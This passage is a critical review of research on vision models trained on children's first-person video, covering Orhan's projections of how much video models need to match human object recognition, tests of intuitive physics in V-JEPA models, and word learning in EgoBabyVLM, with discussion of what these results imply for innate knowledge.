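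The results are most striking for outlining objects, where the larger model did much better than the smaller one when trained on the mix but hardly any better when trained on children's video. The children's video may be too scarce or too uniform for a large model to benefit from its size. We can't determine which from this comparison, because the mix is both more varied and eight times as large. Kinetics-400 is closer to BabyView in hours, which makes for a cleaner comparison.

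Training on children's video affected other algorithms differently. The standard version of V-JEPA2, a video model that predicts abstract features of hidden regions instead of their pixels, got 96% of the physical events right, while the version trained on BabyView got 37%. But the BabyView version was better at outlining objects, scoring 0.373 against 0.252. The image model DINOv3 scored 0.484 with either kind of training, though its standard version did better on sharper pictures (0.568 against 0.519). The effect of training on everyday video thus depends on both the algorithm and the test, and HVM-1's gap of 3 to 9 points may not hold for other methods.

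Aw and colleagues also measured how well the models predict activity in the visual cortex of people, recorded with a brain scanner, and of macaques, recorded with implanted electrodes. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed a set of pictures, and fitted a linear formula to predict the brain responses from that activity. They tested the formula on pictures left out of the fitting. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as the noise in the recordings allows.

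Switching from standard training video to BabyView reduced V-JEPA2's score by an average of 10.4% in the higher visual areas. The smaller Zero-shot World Model's score fell by 2.1%, and the larger one's by 1.5%. V-JEPA2's drop grew from 3.4% in the earliest visual area to 16.2% in the highest.

Aw and colleagues conclude that their training objective handles children's video better. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. The standard V-JEPA2 learned from far more video than the 7,000-hour mix, so it stood to lose more from the switch to BabyView. It also started from a higher score (1.07, against 0.99 and 1.03 for the two sizes of the Zero-shot World Model). After training on BabyView, V-JEPA2 scored 0.96 and the Zero-shot World Model 0.97 or 1.01. Aw and colleagues advise caution about scores above 1, where errors in estimating the noise have a large effect.

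## How accuracy grows with more video, and what that says about innate structure

HVM-1 learned from far less video than a person sees while growing up. Orhan has tried several times to estimate how much such models would improve with more, each time by training on fractions of the available video and extending the trend. In 2021, Orhan estimated that models would need a million to a billion years of video to match people at recognising objects, but the 2023 estimate was a little over two years.

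### From a billion years to 20,000 hours

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) trained image models on 1,301 hours of video, essentially HVM-1's collection without Ego4D, and trained others on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it. Each tenfold increase in video added about the same number of percentage points to ImageNet accuracy. Extending this trend to 90% accuracy gives the amount of video a model would need to match people.

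The 90% threshold comes from an experiment in which two people labelled ImageNet pictures with the help of 13 examples per category. One was right 94.9% of the time and the other 88%, counting five guesses per picture. To match those conditions, Orhan fine-tuned the models on 13 labelled pictures per category, about 1% of the ImageNet training set, and then tried two easier protocols. The table shows the years of round-the-clock video needed to reach 90%:

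| Test protocol | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on about 1% of labels | 0.9 million | 1.4 billion |
| Fine-tuning on 2% of labels | 6,400 | 2.3 million |
| Linear probe with all the labels | 3.9 | 1,000 |

(Temporal classification is the algorithm from the 2020 study, which learns to identify the stretch of video a frame came from.)

The 3.9 years look achievable, but a linear probe freezes the network and trains one final layer on all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled training pictures. No child gets that many labels, and Orhan says the protocol is not relevant to comparisons with people.

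The other estimates are extremely sensitive to the slope of the line. With all 1,301 hours, the two algorithms scored almost the same under the strictest protocol, 42.6% and 43.7%. The estimates imply that temporal classification gained about 7 points per tenfold increase in video and DINO about 5. That small difference in slope is why the estimate is a million years for temporal classification and a billion for DINO. Temporal classification gets the better forecast mainly because it did worse with very little video, which made its line steeper. The 95% confidence interval for DINO runs from 30 million to 300 billion years.

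In 2023, Orhan added Ego4D and varied the size of the model and the resolution of the images as well as the amount of video. This produced 78 trained models, with 22 million to 633 million parameters and 224×224 to 476×476 pixels. Orhan fitted their accuracies with a product of three terms, each linear in a logarithm:

$$A = (a_1 + b_1 \log n)(a_2 + b_2 \log d)(a_3 + b_3 \log r)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy, $n$ the amount of video, $d$ the number of parameters and $r$ the number of pixels per image. The $a$s and $b$s are fitted constants.

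If $d$ and $r$ stay fixed, the last two terms are constant, and the formula reduces to the straight line from the 2021 study. That constant multiplies the slope, so a larger model with sharper images gains more from the same extra video. The two answers are compatible because the 2021 study measured the slope for small networks at 224×224 pixels, and the new formula also gives 1 million to 100 million years for the smallest 2023 model at that resolution.

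Scaling all three together gives much more encouraging projections:

| | Video (hours) | Parameters | Pixels | Accuracy, about 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 4,971 | 0.6 billion | 476×476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Everything doubled (projected) | about 10,000 | 1.3 billion | 672×672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Everything quadrupled (projected) | about 20,000 | 2.5 billion | 952×952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

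Only the last column supports the claim of human-level accuracy. Under the protocol that copies the human experiment, the projection is 83.5%, which is 6.5 points short of human level. Orhan argues that extra labels partly make up for the labelled examples people had met before the experiment. That's reasonable, since people knew what a dog was before they saw 13 photographs in a laboratory, but we don't know how many extra labels would be fair. The choice matters a lot, because doubling the labels added 11.6 points for the largest model trained, about as much as the projected gain from doubling the video, parameters and pixels together. The better of the two human labellers would still beat 93.6%.

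The formula also sets no upper limit on accuracy. Because it multiplies three growing terms, each further doubling adds at least as much as the last, and one more would push the final column past 100%. Real accuracy has to level off before that. Orhan tried two more flexible formulas, which gave broadly consistent results, but had warned in 2021 that a straight line would almost certainly start to fail near human accuracy.

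Matching people on altered pictures would take more. Orhan projects that a model with 15.8 billion parameters, trained on 14.2 years of video with images of 2380×2380 pixels, would reach 70.6% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for people. That projection again relies on 2% of the ImageNet labels. With only the 321 practice pictures from the human experiment, the projected accuracy is 45.0%.

There is now enough video to test the ImageNet projection directly. DreamDojo has 44,000 hours of first-person footage, more than twice what the test requires. The computation also looks manageable, because a masked autoencoder that hides 80% of the 4,624 patches in a 952×952-pixel image has to encode only about 925.

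HVM-1 trains on clips instead of separate frames, but it uses the same hours of video and the same model size as the largest 2023 model, so it is not that test. HVM-1@448 scored 77.3% with 2% of the labels, about halfway between the largest 2023 model and the projection for doubling everything. Orhan concludes that human-level recognition may be even easier to reach than the 2023 estimate suggested. That depends on how quickly clip-trained models improve with scale, and the HVM-1 results show the effect of higher resolution but not of more video or more parameters. Going from 224×224 to 448×448 pixels added 6.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the image models, which is a good sign.

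### HVM-1 and the child S trend

Orhan and colleagues estimated the trend for action recognition separately, by training video models on all 194 hours from child S and on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of them. By their estimate, a hundredfold increase in video would raise accuracy on SSV2 with 50 examples per action by about 20 points, or 10 points for each tenfold increase.

HVM-1 had about 26 times as much video as child S's model, so the trend predicts a gain of

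$$10 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{4971}{194}\right) \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

Child S's model scored close to 43%, which puts the prediction at about 57%. HVM-1 reached 67.7% at the same resolution.

Orhan gives two possible explanations. HVM-1's video is more varied, since it comes from hundreds of people instead of one child, and the models' training also differed in subtler ways. Orhan left the matter open because estimating a new trend from the larger collection would take a lot of computing.

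The later retraining of child S's model strongly supports the second explanation. With the same 194 hours of video, better training raised the model's score on the 164 actions outside the toddler set from 43% to 64%, as large a gain as the trend had predicted from a hundred times more video. HVM-1 leads the retrained model by only about 4 points, though the trend predicts 14 from the extra video alone.

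HVM-1 might also improve with a better training schedule, so 4 points isn't a reliable measure of how much 26 times more video helps. But the original trend clearly came from models that had not learned all they could from their data. Any forecast of this kind, including those for ImageNet, assumes that the training method stays the same.

### The argument from learnability

If a generic algorithm learns to recognise objects from video as messy as what infants see, then the messiness doesn't show that infants must be born with some idea of what an object is. They may still be born with one, but a psychologist who believes this needs another reason.

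The argument covers only what a model has learned. HVM-1's ImageNet scores show that a model can learn a lot from mostly first-person video, but not that it can reach human-level recognition. The argument for human-level recognition still depends on the 2023 projection.

In 2021, when the gap between models and people looked enormous, Orhan described two ways to respond. An empiricist could say that children learn from much more than video, but would have to show that the extra input closes the gap. A rationalist could attribute the gap to biases that evolution built in, but would have to show that building similar biases into models closes it. By 2023, Orhan had sided with the empiricist on object recognition, concluding that human-level accuracy is achievable "without any substantive inductive biases".

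One objection is that the tests use labels, which Orhan and colleagues accept may be psychologically unrealistic. This objection has some force because the ImageNet scores depend heavily on the number of labels, but models trained on the same labels without pretraining perform poorly.

Another objection is that the models have no body and no senses apart from vision. This mostly helps the empiricist. If a model succeeds with less information than a child has, the child needs innate knowledge even less. If the model fails, the missing information might be the reason.

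The harder problem is that the camera wearer shapes the video. People turn towards what interests them, pick things up and bring them close. If infants have an innate tendency to look at faces or hands, their video will contain plenty of them, and a model trained on it benefits from that tendency without having it. Most of HVM-1's footage comes from adults, who already know what objects are and what to do with them. The results therefore show what a generic algorithm can learn from video that knowledgeable people have shaped. But a learner that could choose its own views might do better than HVM-1, which can only learn from what the camera recorded.

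In *Beyond learnability*, Yuan credits Orhan and Lake's image models with showing that learning without innate biases is computationally plausible. That leaves open how children actually learn, and Yuan considers what such models could reveal about it. Yuan suggests that seeing the same object from many angles, such as a spoon at the kitchen table, may help a child group objects by similarity. Newborns' blurry vision may also help by drawing attention to overall shape. Researchers could test both ideas by changing the training video and seeing what the models learn. HVM-1's accuracy scores alone don't distinguish between these accounts.

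### Innate machinery without innate concepts

Aw and colleagues take a position between empiricism and rationalism, which they call "architectural nativism". They argue that scale is enough when data is abundant, but that a learner with as little data as a child needs some built-in structure: an architecture, a learning algorithm and a few fixed procedures for extracting information from what the network has learned. On this view, the concepts come from experience. They suggest that evolution could have supplied the procedures as neural circuits simple enough for the genome to specify.

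Part of their evidence is that asymmetric masking benefits the Zero-shot World Model. The way they read out its knowledge also matters. When they replaced their own procedures with a simpler comparison of the same network's internal features, performance fell on tracking objects, estimating depth and outlining objects.

The line between machinery and concepts is less clear than this suggests. Aw and colleagues' procedure for outlining objects has a built-in definition of an object as something whose parts move together. Spelke and other nativists could reasonably call that an innate concept. But Aw and colleagues do show that the rest, such as which pixels will move together in a given scene, can be learned from a child's video.

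HVM-1 has no such procedures and relies on labelled fine-tuning instead, so its results don't show how a child would use what the network learns from unlabelled video. The results are therefore compatible with architectural nativism.

### Intuitive physics

Much of the case for innate knowledge concerns physics rather than object naming. Infants under a year old look longer when an object seems to vanish or pass through another, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Orhan didn't test HVM-1 on such events, but other researchers have tested related models. They show a model two nearly identical videos, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model predicts what comes next in each video and passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

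Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Like V-JEPA2, it predicts features instead of pixels. It scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, and 66% and 62% on two others. It did well on object permanence but was no better than untrained networks on collisions and solidity. A version trained on only 128 hours of instructional video still scored over 70% on every property they considered. They conclude that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require core knowledge, Spelke's term for innate systems that represent things like objects and space.

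This supports the argument from learnability, but doesn't extend it to HVM-1's algorithm. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels as HVM-1 does, scored close to chance. Pixel errors depend heavily on texture and lighting, so they may be a poor measure of surprise, and the low score doesn't prove that the network had learned nothing about physics. The training video also mattered, since V-JEPA was almost at chance after training on SSV2 alone. Garrido and colleagues left video from children to future work.

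Two studies have since tried it. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and used a harder benchmark, IntPhys2, which has moving cameras and more realistic lighting:

| Model | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| Masked autoencoder from Orhan and colleagues | SAYCam | 53% |
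| V-JEPA | Instructional video, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly internet video | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Su and colleagues suggest that models may need data about their own movements and actions as well as video. They may be right, but the table doesn't show that children's video is the problem, because the models trained on other video did no better. The same 128-hour model did well on the original IntPhys, so much of the difference between the two studies comes from the benchmark.

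In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a small V-JEPA model on BabyView. It stayed near 50% on one benchmark and reached the mid-50s on IntPhys. A larger V-JEPA model trained on internet video did much better, but it had about seven times as many parameters and processed roughly 100 times as many clips, so the comparison isn't a fair test of children's video either.

They also checked whether the prediction error was higher at the place and time of the impossible event, and often it wasn't. The SAYCam model scored about 80% on continuity (the principle that objects move along unbroken paths) when they averaged the error over the whole picture, but only 54% when they counted just the region where the violation was visible. Most of its apparent success therefore came from irrelevant parts of the video. The larger model's score rose from about 68% to 73% under the same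 check, so high scores on these tests aren't always misleading.

### Learning words

Children also learn what things are called, usually from speech that only loosely matches what they are looking at. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of model on pictures or video paired with language. They then tested whether the models could match words and sentences to pictures, with chance at 50%:

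| Training data | CLIP+ (matches pictures with text) | LLaVA (generates captions) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Lin and colleagues kept the datasets similar in size and attribute the differences to how well the language describes what is in view. To test this, they mismatched captions in CLIP+. Its score fell to 61.2% when they shuffled three quarters of the captions and to 48.8% when they shuffled all of them, so CLIP+ still easily beat BabyView with only a quarter of its captions correct. Either far less than a quarter of the speech in BabyView describes what the camera shows, or something else about the video makes it harder to learn from.

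This is a serious but not absolute limit on what current algorithms can learn from everyday experience. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier model by Vong and colleagues that learned to match some words with objects from 61 hours of one SAYCam child's recordings, but note that questions remain about how robust and general its learning was.

The failure doesn't show that children have innate knowledge of words or their meanings. Children can follow a speaker's gaze and connect a word with something they saw a minute ago or are about to pick up. Lin and colleagues propose giving models similar abilities, including attention to gaze and pointing, and a longer memory. If that worked, the nature-nurture question would become whether children learn to follow a gaze or are born inclined to.
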